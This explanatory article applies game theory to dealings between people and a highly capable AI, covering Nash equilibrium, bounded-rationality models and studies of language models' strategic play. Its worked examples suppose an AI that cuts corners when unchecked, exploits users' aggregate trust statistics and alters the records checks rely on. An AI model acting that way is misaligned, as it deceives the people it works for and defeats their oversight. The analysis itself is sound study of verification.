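# Game theory between a highly capable AI and humans: equilibrium, advantage and manipulation

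## What is a Nash equilibrium, and where does a player's intelligence enter it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Economists apply it to auctions, insurance and bargaining, political scientists to voting and arms control, and biologists to contests between animals. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts that the mathematician John Nash worked it out in his first fourteen months as a graduate student at Princeton. It earned him a share of the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics.

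The definition of a Nash equilibrium includes no measure of a player's intelligence, though the concept seems a natural tool for studying dealings between people and a highly capable AI. In those dealings, the AI predicts people well, while people predict it poorly, know less than it does and act partly on emotion. Any advantage the AI has must therefore come from another part of the model.

### One small game, worked through

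To set up a game, a theorist lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants an outcome, whether for money, safety, revenge or any other reason.

Suppose a person hands a task to an AI, which can do the work properly or cut corners. The person doesn't know which the AI has done and must decide whether to check the work or trust it. Checking lowers the person's payoff a little, but trusting bad work lowers it much more. The table lists the person's payoff first and the AI's second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

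| | AI works properly | AI cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Person checks | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. The person's best response is to trust if the AI works properly (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to check if it cuts corners (2 rather than 0). The AI's best response is to cut corners if the person trusts (3 rather than 2) and to work properly if the person checks (2 rather than 0). In each of the four cells, one player would do better by switching actions, so no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium.

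The game's only equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which each player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the person checks with probability *q*. The AI gets 2 if it works properly, whatever the person does, and 3(1 − *q*) on average if it cuts corners. These are equal when *q* = 1/3. Now suppose the AI works properly with probability *p*. On average, the person gets 4*p* from trusting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from checking. These are equal when *p* = 2/3. If the person checks a third of the time and the AI works properly two thirds of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. At this equilibrium, the person gets 8/3 (about 2.67) on average and the AI gets 2.

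Oddly, the person's equilibrium checking rate depends entirely on the AI's payoffs, and the AI's rate of proper work depends on the person's. If undetected bad work became more damaging to the person, they would still check one third of the time, but the AI would work properly more often. So the person has to know the AI's payoffs to calculate their own equilibrium strategy.

A player's security level (or maxmin value) is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Here the person can guarantee 2 by always checking, since trusting with any probability would lower their average payoff against an AI that cuts corners. The AI can also guarantee 2, by always working properly. In equilibrium, the person's average payoff is above their security level, while the AI's equals its own.

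The checking game is a general-sum game. The players' interests partly conflict, but both prefer trust and proper work to a shortcut that the person catches. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's equilibrium payoff equals their security level, so a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent who cannot predict the flip.

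### The definition

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated the concept for any finite number of players. For two players with payoff functions *u*₁ and *u*₂, a pair of strategies (*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) is an equilibrium if

*u*₁(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂\*) for every strategy *s*₁ of player 1, and

*u*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *u*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂) for every strategy *s*₂ of player 2.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. His proof takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would have paid that player more than the current mix. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that this shift leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no action would pay a player more than their current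 mix, so the combination is an equilibrium. The proof does not establish whether any player could find it.

These inequalities contain only players, strategies and payoffs, with no term for memory, speed, insight or skill at reading other people. Matching pennies has the same equilibrium whether a brilliant forecaster plays against a distracted child or another brilliant forecaster, and each player's average payoff at that equilibrium is zero.

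In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the other player actually does. Real players respond to what they think the other will do, so those who choose by thinking can count on an equilibrium only if their beliefs about each other are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a simple example. Ann and Bob each earn 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Ann is certain that Bob will choose the second option, so she chooses it too. Bob is certain that Ann will choose the first, so he chooses that. Both get nothing because their beliefs were wrong, even though each responded optimally to those beliefs.

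Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, objects that classical game theory assumes every player has the same psychology of beliefs and desires, and that this assumption does not carry over to dealings between people and AI. This is a fair criticism of the usual reasons for expecting players to reach an equilibrium, which rely on psychology to explain why the players' expectations should be right. It is less fair as a criticism of the definition, which assumes no psychology and which biologists use for animals that nobody credits with strategic reasoning.

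### Where correct beliefs could come from

Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium, both in the last pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis and, according to Kuhn and colleagues, in none of his other publications. In the first, which he called "mass action", many participants play the same game repeatedly and gradually learn how well each action does against the population they meet, without having to reason about one another. In the second, rational prediction, a player works out from the structure of the game what rational opponents would do. This is far more demanding, and when a game has more than one equilibrium, reasoning alone may not single one out. History and culture can supply the missing expectations in some cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, above all when the players mainly want to coordinate. For example, a driver expects oncoming cars to keep to the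 usual side of the road without needing a theory of their drivers.

For players who have no such shared history, *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) sets out what knowledge would be enough for equilibrium. A player's *conjecture* is a probability distribution over the other player's actions, and to *know* something is to give it probability 1. A player is *rational* if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs. Players have *mutual knowledge* of a fact when each of them knows it, even if neither knows that the other does. (Common knowledge is much stronger, because it also requires each to know that the other knows, and so on without end.) The paper's theorem for two players is that if they have mutual knowledge of both payoff functions, of each other's rationality and of both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

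The checking game illustrates the proof. The person knows the AI's payoffs, that the AI is rational, and what it expects the person to do. Any action the person thinks the AI might take must therefore be a best response to that expectation, since otherwise the person would have given it probability zero. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. Each player's conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses to the other's conjecture, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

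The theorem rules out every pair of conjectures except "proper work with probability 2/3" and "a check with probability 1/3". Suppose, for example, that the person is 90% sure the AI will work properly. A rational person would then trust it, for an expected payoff of 3.6 against 2.9 from checking. An AI that knew this would be certain of trust and would cut corners. But a person who knew that the AI would cut corners could not still be 90% sure of proper work.

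On this reading, no player has to randomize. The probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the other player's uncertainty about what its owner will do. The players' beliefs are in equilibrium, but their actions may not be. Even with exactly these conjectures, the person can trust the AI on a day when it cuts corners.

Aumann and Brandenburger call their conditions sufficient but not necessary, because players can blunder into an equilibrium by accident. However, the guarantee of equilibrium fails if any one condition is dropped. With three or more players, as when an AI deals with a whole public, the guarantee requires more knowledge. In one of their examples, two people play matching pennies while a third chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they do not. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But the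 third player thinks there is a 3/4 chance of a match, and so takes the bet, which looks worth 2.25. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the coins are independent, the bet is worth 1.5, and the third player declines it. To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players have common knowledge of one another's conjectures and also a *common prior*, meaning that all their differences of opinion come from differences in information. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* ultimately expresses dissatisfaction with this way of justifying equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

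### What fails when one side is far more capable

Even one person and one AI will rarely meet the two-player conditions, and the failures do not fall evenly.

Payoffs are the plainest case. An AI can learn a good deal about what people want from the enormous record of what people have done and written. The person has nothing comparable to consult about the AI, and in the checking game that ignorance matters, since the person's equilibrium strategy depends on the AI's payoffs. Mutual knowledge of rationality fails from the other direction. The person may be right to treat the AI as a consistent maximiser, but the AI has every reason not to treat the person as one. (Emotion alone is not the problem here. Someone who takes revenge because revenge is what they want is maximising their payoff. The condition fails when anger or haste leads people to choose badly by their own lights.)

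Knowledge of conjectures is the hardest condition to meet. Aumann and Brandenburger ask how one player could know what another thinks, and give the example of a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not want to make too much of the story. It applies even less well to an AI, because a person might have excellent grounds for believing that an AI forecasts people well and still not know what it forecasts for them.

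So one half of the proof can hold without the other. An AI that knows the person's beliefs, and how the person acts on them, can choose a best response to what the person will actually do, but the person's beliefs need not match what the AI will do. For example, a person who is 90% sure that the AI will do the work properly, and so trusts it, gets 0 from an AI that knows this and cuts corners, although checking would have secured 2. Equilibrium analysis normally starts by assuming that this mismatch doesn't occur, and intelligence enters when that assumption fails.

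Equilibrium can still be relevant to unequal players, because Nash's mass-action route to it doesn't require insight. Someone who has given the same AI a thousand tasks and checked a third of them at random has a good idea of how often it cuts corners, even without a theory of how it thinks. That estimate is reliable only if the AI behaves in the next task as it did in the last thousand.

### What "smarter" runs together

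In game theory, "asymmetric" describes the structure of a game's payoffs, not a difference in the players' intelligence. Nash's paper defines a symmetry of a game as a relabelling of the strategies, possibly one that exchanges the players, that leaves the structure of payoffs unchanged. The checking game has no symmetry that exchanges the players, because a person who checks and an AI that cuts corners have different things to gain, however intelligent the AI is. Matching pennies does have such a symmetry, even when one player is very good at predicting the other. Below, the "stronger player" means the one who predicts the other better, who need not have more power or better options.

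When people speak of a smarter player, they may mean one with advantages other than prediction, such as private information. John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to analyse games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs. In his approach, each player has a *type*, known only to that player, and the others assign probabilities to the possible types. Theorists call these Bayesian games. Suppose that four in five AIs are of a careful type that always prefers to work properly, that the rest have the payoffs in the table, and that the person cannot tell them apart. Trusting gives the person at least 3.2 on average, while checking gives 2.8 if the rest cut corners and never more than 3. So the person always trusts, and an AI of the less careful type always cuts corners and gets 3, where it would get 2 if the person knew its type. The person makes no error in this example. By convention,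 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyone in a Bayesian game chooses optimally given what they know, so the model can represent an AI that knows more than the person but not one that thinks better.

Perfectly rational players cannot differ in how well they think, so a model of players with different reasoning abilities needs a different starting point. The classical ideal is an agent who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can solve any optimisation problem. Most formal models also assume that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out a strange consequence: someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would be obliged to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* for the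 alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports he defined as rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that an organism actually has in its environment. Players with bounded rationality can differ in how well they reason. One may follow the chain "she thinks that I think that she thinks" for more steps than another, as in level-k models, or choose the better action more reliably, as in quantal response models.

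Deep reasoning and good prediction often go together, but they are separate abilities. A system could forecast a person's next move from patterns in past behaviour without any view about the person's reasoning. In the checking game, a person who keeps checking a third of the time against an AI that foresees which third averages 1 instead of 2.67. The AI needs only a good forecast for this, not deep reasoning. It doesn't need a good forecast to exploit a gap in awareness. If it can alter the records that a check relies on, and the person has never imagined that it could, the person is reasoning well about a payoff table that omits this option.

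The ability to commit has the least to do with intelligence. Commitment means binding oneself to a strategy in a way the other player can see before choosing. At the Nobel seminar for Nash's prize, Harsanyi distinguished non-cooperative games by the players' inability to do this, so a player who gains the power to commit is in effect playing a different game. Suppose the person publishes a binding rule that a random 35% of the work will be checked. The AI now gets 1.95 on average from cutting corners and 2 from working properly, so it works properly. The person gets 3.65, almost a point more than in the equilibrium without commitment. As the checking rate falls towards one third, the person's payoff approaches 11/3, or about 3.67. This limit is the person's *Stackelberg value*, which is what a player can get by committing first to the best strategy while the other player best-responds. The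 AI could also gain by committing, though less. If it could bind itself to work properly just over two thirds of the time, the person would trust it, and its payoff would be just under 7/3 instead of 2.

Commitment helps in both directions here, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the payoffs a leader can get in such games are, taken as a set, at least as high as the leader's Nash equilibrium payoffs when both players choose at once. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds that, except in games with certain exact ties, if the best commitment is to a single fixed action, then that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. If the action were not a best response to the reply, the leader could earn more by playing a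 better action with a probability too small to change the reply. So commitment gives a player a higher payoff than any equilibrium of the original game only when the player commits to a probability, as with the published rate of checks.

The follower has to be able to see that probability and believe it will hold. An AI may not meet that requirement if nobody can inspect its workings, however well it reasons, whereas an organisation with a fixed audit rule and outside inspectors may meet it quite easily.

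## How is equilibrium defined when one player misreads the other?

Nash equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other to be true, so it cannot describe a person who is wrong about an AI. Behavioural economists have defined several equilibria that can. In most of them, players still choose the best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs can be false. In quantal response equilibrium, players have true beliefs but don't reliably choose the best response.

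### Guessing two thirds of the average

Each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the target can't be above 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and on toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Real players often guess higher, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) stresses that they do so in a regular way, which means theorists can model their behaviour.

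Rosemarie Nagel, and separately Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, published the explanation that economists now call level-k reasoning in 1995. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, for an average of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the resulting formula, which for this game is

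*s*ₖ = (2/3)ᵏ × 50.

A level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Each misjudges how far other people think by assuming that everyone else stops exactly one step earlier. A theorist can add a player who judges this correctly by giving that player the true mix of levels and working out the best response to it.

Suppose half of a large crowd reasons at level 1 and half at level 2. The average guess is 27.8, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, about 18.5. The equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 18.5, which is worse than the level-1 players, who miss by 14.8. Reasoning one level beyond everyone else doesn't give the best guess either, because a level-3 guess of 14.8 misses by 3.7, the same as a level-2 guess. A player who knows the theory but not how the crowd reasons will therefore lose to the crowd, while a player with an accurate model of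 people can do better by leaving the equilibrium.

More reasoning can also hurt the weaker player. In the checking game, a level-1 person imagines an AI that works properly half the time, so they check, which gives them an expected 2.5 rather than the 2 from trusting. If the AI foresees this, it works properly, and the person gets 3, more than their equilibrium average of 2.67. A level-2 person notices that an AI facing random checks would do better to work properly, so they trust it. If the AI foresees this, it cuts corners, and the person gets 0.

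Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong's *cognitive hierarchy* (2004) makes the mistake less extreme. A level-k player now takes account of all the lower levels, and gets their relative shares right, but still imagines that nobody else thinks as far. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of level *h*, the player believes that the share is

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)].

Theorists usually assume *f* is a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* combines the two models in one formula. At one end of its range, a player considers only the level just below, and at the other, they weigh all lower levels by their true shares. The table compares the guesses, using τ = 1.5 as an example.

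| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

The last row matters most for a highly capable player. In the level-k model, a player with unlimited reasoning guesses the equilibrium number. In the cognitive hierarchy model, that player guesses 22.3, which is two thirds of this crowd's actual average guess (33.5), because a player far up the hierarchy has a nearly correct view of everyone else. Both models treat a smarter player as one who reasons through more steps, but those extra steps lead to a better forecast only in the cognitive hierarchy model.

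### True beliefs and unreliable choices

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium* (1995) has players who choose better actions more often, but not always. In its usual "logit" form, a player takes action *a* with probability

σ(*a*) = exp(λ*v*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*v*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*, and *v* is the average payoff of an action against the way the other player really behaves, slips included. The parameter λ measures reliability. At λ = 0 the player chooses blindly, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that such an equilibrium exists for every λ, by the same fixed-point theorem that Nash used.

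In the checking game with λ = 1 for both players, the person checks about 52% of the time and the AI works properly about 64% of the time. Unlike in the Nash equilibrium, the person checks more as bad work becomes more damaging. If their payoff from trusting bad work falls from 0 to −2, they check about 62% of the time.

Suppose the AI makes no slips, so its λ is infinite, while the person still has λ = 1. If the person checked more than a third of the time, the AI would always work properly, and the person would then check less than a third of the time. If the person checked less than a third of the time, the AI would always cut corners, and the person would then check far more often. So in equilibrium the person checks exactly a third of the time, which someone with λ = 1 does only if the AI works properly about 90% of the time.

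The person then averages 3.36, compared with 2.67 when both players are perfectly reliable, while the AI still gets 2. A perfect optimiser would stop checking an AI with such a good record, but this person still checks sometimes, which keeps the AI from gaining by taking shortcuts. The result depends on the person correctly estimating how often the AI works properly. Quantal response equilibrium assumes this, so it is a better model of a player who sometimes chooses badly than of one who misreads the other player.

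### Missing what an action reveals

Other players can forecast how often something will happen and still misunderstand what it tells them. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *cursed equilibrium* (2005) is about people who know how often others take each action, but underrate how much those actions depend on private information. Let σ(*a* | *t*) be the probability that an opponent with information *t* takes action *a*, and σ̄(*a*) the average of this over everything the opponent might know. A cursed player believes that the probability is

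χσ̄(*a*) + (1 − χ)σ(*a* | *t*).

A player with χ = 0 has correct beliefs about how opponents' actions depend on what they know, while a player with χ = 1 is fully cursed and sees no connection between the two.

Suppose an AI is selling a business for its owner. The AI knows what the business is worth to the owner, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The business is worth 50% more to a buyer, who doesn't know the owner's value and can make one offer. The AI accepts any offer of at least the owner's value. If it accepts an offer of 40, the business is worth between 0 and 40 to the owner, or 20 on average, so it is worth an average of only 30 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is 0.

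A fully cursed buyer correctly expects higher offers to succeed more often, but thinks the business is worth 75 on average whether or not the AI accepts. They maximise (*b*/100)(75 − *b*) and offer 37.5. On average they lose about 3.5, and the owner gains about 7. A half-cursed buyer (χ = 1/2) offers 30 and loses 2.25 on average, while a buyer with χ = 0 would avoid this loss. The AI only has to know what the business is worth, without predicting or persuading anyone, because the buyer's loss comes from their own mistaken inference.

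Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, starts from a similar gap but explains it by the data that people have. In a complex world, nobody can collect enough evidence to learn how others behave in every situation. People learn averages over groups of similar situations instead, and assume that the average applies to each situation in the group. If *P*(*c*) is how often situation *c* comes up, and σ(*a* | *c*) is how often others take action *a* in it, then the player expects *a* throughout the group with probability

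β(*a*) = Σ *P*(*c*)σ(*a* | *c*) / Σ *P*(*c*),

with both sums running over the situations in the group. An *analogy-based expectation equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every player best-responds to such averages and the averages are true. Jehiel thinks of it as the end of a learning process, in which each new player receives summary statistics about past play and then adds to them.

Suppose a person gives an AI many tasks, and the person's payoffs in each are those of the checking game. In nine out of ten tasks, the AI has nothing to gain from a shortcut, so it works properly. In the tenth, it has the payoffs in the table. The person knows only how often the AI works properly overall. If the AI cuts corners on every tempting task, it still works properly 90% of the time, which is enough for the person to trust it on everything. Given that trust, cutting corners on the tempting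 tasks is the AI's best response. The person's average payoff is then 3.6. If they kept separate records for the two kinds of task, they could trust the AI on the first kind and play the ordinary equilibrium on the second, for an average of about 3.87.

The person's figure of 90% is correct, and another thousand tasks would only confirm it. But they don't divide the tasks into the right categories, so they base their expectations about rare situations mostly on common ones. This seems a more realistic account of how people might misjudge an AI than a simple error about how deeply it reasons, since users often see an overall success rate but seldom see it broken down by what the system stood to gain.

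In Jehiel's framework, each player has their own way of grouping situations. A player who gets everything right puts each situation in its own group. A player can also be unsure how the other groups situations, so an AI might know the facts without knowing which ones a particular person has lumped together. If the buyer of the business puts all the seller's possible information into a single group, the buyer is again fully cursed. In Ettinger and Jehiel's model of deception, discussed below, one player exploits another's coarse grouping.

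### A proposal for games between people and AI

All these definitions assume that the players randomize independently. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (October 2026), Zhao, Jain and Subramanian proposed a concept that drops this assumption, with games between people and AI agents in mind.

It builds on Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*. In that concept, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution ρ and privately tells each player their own part. A traffic light does something like this for two drivers at a crossing. The distribution is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. For a player told to take action *a*, the gain from switching to *a*′, weighted by how often the advice comes up, is

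*R*(*a* → *a*′) = Σ ρ(*a*, *b*)[*u*(*a*′, *b*) − *u*(*a*, *b*)],

where *b* runs over the other players' actions. Correlated equilibrium requires every such gain to be zero or less. Zhao and colleagues allow it to be as large as a *slack* γ, which can differ for each player and each action. Many distributions usually satisfy these looser conditions, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making all combinations equally likely. They prove that each set of slacks gives exactly one prediction.

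An exact optimiser facing a fallible person would have slacks of zero, while the person's would be positive. The slacks measure only how much payoff a player forgoes, so they don't distinguish a mistaken belief from a careless choice.

The main test used twelve two-by-two games for which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had published human results. Zhao and colleagues added 201,600 one-off decisions by six OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series. They measured the distance between predicted and observed play with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistic that is 0 for a perfect match.

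| Who played | Cases | Correlated quantal response | Logit quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI with AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People with AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new concept fits human play much better and AI play slightly better. It also did better in 111 of 147 pairings of AI models in games with more actions, and in all 56 groupings of models in a three-player game. But it did worse on the cases pairing people with AI, which are featured in the paper's subtitle. No person actually played against an AI in these cases. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the published frequencies of human choices by the frequencies of AI choices in their own data, which rules out any correlation between the two. A concept designed to capture correlation had little chance of doing better on such data, so how well it describes real games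 between people and AI is still unknown.

### Do AI systems play equilibrium strategies?

The table also shows that both concepts fit AI play far worse than human play, so it would be a mistake to treat AI players as the theory's perfect optimisers. One reason for the poor fit may be that some models choose the same action nearly every time, which the preference for high entropy handles badly.

Older models departed from equilibrium in obvious ways. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, put six models from 2024 and 2025 through rock-paper-scissors experiments that other researchers had run with people. One opponent was a program that repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People finished about 6.4 wins ahead of it on average, while the models finished about 6.4 wins behind. Claude 3.7 was the only model to finish ahead.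 Against a second program, with a different rule, the models did better than the people. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a constant, which leaves its equilibria unchanged. The models' willingness to cooperate still changed with the stakes, and with whether the instructions were in English or Vietnamese.

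*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) examines the internal activity of four smaller open models as they played 144 two-by-two games. Fitting their choices with a combination of level-k and quantal response placed three of them near level 1, like the human players, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at about level 2. A simple classifier could recover from the models' internal activity which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but it did no better than chance on the opponent's payoffs. This is consistent with level-1 play, since a player who expects the opponent to choose at random has no need to consider the opponent's payoffs. Ferraz and colleagues caution, however, that a fitted level describes a system's choices and doesn't show how it arrived at them.

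These models are well behind the best current ones. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and ten others on computer-generated betting games, which no model could have memorised. The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly and had five frontier models play against the solutions. All five broke even, which is the most any player can expect against an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. In the solved games where the researchers scored individual decisions, 99.1% of Astra's moves were as good as any alternative against equilibrium play.

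However, none of the models randomized as the equilibrium requires. Shadarevian and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy is a mixture of actions, and Astra varied its answer at only 9% of those points. An opponent who knew this could still have won only about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra.

Astra showed a bigger weakness in a three-card game in which the equilibrium strategy is to bluff sometimes with the lowest card. It worked out this strategy and bluffed against Llama 3.3, a much weaker model that called every time. Astra lost six chips on each bluff and did badly in this game, although it ranked first overall. Like the player who guesses 0 in the guessing game, it played the equilibrium strategy against an opponent who did not. Astra had little chance to do better, since each match was a single deal against an unnamed opponent.

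Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. On a scale from the worst possible reply (0) to the best (1), frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 with the description (scores above 1 are due to sampling error). Without it, the two frontier models tested scored 0.81 and 0.71. It is therefore a good approximation to assume that the best current models optimise perfectly in small betting games when they know what the opponent will do. There is much weaker evidence that they can work out the opponent's strategy themselves, which is the ability that defines the stronger player.

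Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models play well-known games close to equilibrium because they have absorbed the textbook solutions, and that they should make distinctive mistakes on unfamiliar games. The results on generated games are evidence against the second claim, at least for frontier models, though general knowledge of poker may have helped them. Teo's survey of published abstracts includes a 2025 study in which models played the guessing game with more sophistication than the original human participants. But sophistication doesn't win that game, since any guess below 14.8 loses to half the players in the crowd described above. In another 2025 study, people chose significantly lower numbers when they thought their opponents were language models rather than people. They seem to expect an AI to play closer to equilibrium than people do, and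 whether this helps them depends on whether the AI anticipates their lower guesses.

### Can free parameters fit anything?

The main objection to all these concepts is that the theorist must choose numbers or categories for them: the distribution of levels, level-0 behaviour, λ, χ, the grouping of situations, and the slacks. With enough freedom in these choices, a model explains nothing, because it can fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

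Some of these concepts can fit data more freely than others. Logit quantal response with a single λ has little freedom. In the checking game it allows one pair of frequencies for each λ, from even odds to the Nash equilibrium, and most other pairs would refute it. If a theorist could choose any distribution of errors instead of the logit one, the model could reproduce any frequencies in a single game. Correlated quantal response equilibrium has four slacks in a two-by-two game, although three numbers are enough to describe any distribution over four outcomes. The entropy rule still prevents it from fitting everything, as the results for AI play show. But Zhao and colleagues, who describe their results as in-sample fit, chose the slacks using the same data they compared with the predictions, so the concept's advantage over a one-parameter rival is hard to interpret. Jehiel acknowledges that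 nearly all applications of his concept take the grouping of situations as given, and he lists explaining it as future work.

Level-k models depend heavily on what level 0 does. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, and so on. The equilibrium mostly uses 15 to 17, but college students departed from it significantly, according to *General Social Agents* (2025). Similar students moved noticeably towards 18 to 20 in variants of the game, including one that changed payoffs only when one player asked for 20 and the other for 11. That variant has the same equilibrium as the original, so Nash equilibrium can't explain the shift. The choices of levels 0 to 3 are also unchanged, so a level-k theorist has to say that the students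 reasoned to different depths or started from a different level 0. Critics object that level-k models allow this freedom.

The reply is to estimate the parameters on some data, fix them, and predict other data. Extra parameters then help only if they capture something stable. Ferraz and colleagues compared models this way on data kept out of the fitting, and for GPT-OSS the cognitive hierarchy did slightly better than their level-k model. Studies that use machine learning to predict human play, discussed below, apply the same test on a larger scale.

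Another option is to measure a parameter directly. In one earlier experiment on the guessing game, researchers used participants' messages to teammates to find out what the participants believed level-0 players would do, and classed about a fifth of them as non-strategic. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants more than a decade later. Beliefs about level 0 were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, but guesses were systematically lower. An AI that relied on the old data would therefore have predicted guesses that were too high, even though its estimate of level-0 beliefs was still accurate.

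Even a stable parameter needs care when applied to a different game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* points out that λ depends on the units of payoff, so the same behaviour gives a λ a hundred times smaller when payoffs are in cents rather than dollars. For language models, the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the output is, enters the calculation in the same way as λ. An estimate from choices alone therefore can't distinguish a system that weighs payoffs poorly from one set to answer more randomly.

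## How much does predicting people gain when interests are directly opposed?

Zero-sum games give the stronger player the clearest motive to exploit the weaker one. They also give the weaker player unusually good protection, because a theorem limits how much the stronger player can win, even with a perfect understanding of their opponent.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Let *E*(*x*, *y*) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy *x* and player 2 uses *y*. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

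max over *x* of min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The left side is player 1's security level, which player 1 can guarantee even if player 2 knows *x*. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1, even if player 1 knows *y*. Both sides equal *v*, which game theorists call the value of the game.

So a player who uses an equilibrium strategy averages at least *v* even against an opponent who knows the strategy exactly and has unlimited computing power, as long as the opponent can't see the outcome of each random draw.

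Suppose an AI and a person play matching pennies for one chip a round, and the AI wins when the coins match. If the AI predicts the person's choice correctly with probability *p*, it wins a chip with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 2*p* − 1. A perfect predictor wins a chip every round, and one that is right 60% of the time wins 0.2. If the person flips a fair coin, *p* is 1/2 for every predictor, and the AI's average gain is zero. (Being predictable can only hurt here. It can help when interests partly agree, as with Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet's automata, discussed below.)

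The person doesn't need to understand the AI for this protection to work, but does need to know the equilibrium probabilities. The AI must not see or influence the draw, so a random number generator on a computer the AI controls would not work. The game must also have only two players, with strictly opposed interests. Someone who flips the coin every round can't profit from patterns in the AI's play.

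### Machines that predict human choices

Most people don't flip a coin to make their choices in matching pennies, and they are bad at choosing randomly without one. Claude Shannon described a "mind-reading machine" for this game in a 1953 Bell Laboratories memorandum, and D. W. Hagelbarger published a similar machine in 1956. According to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019), both machines relied on people's inability to make independent random choices. They looked for patterns in how a player's choices followed from earlier results, and predicted that the player would do the same when the situation recurred.

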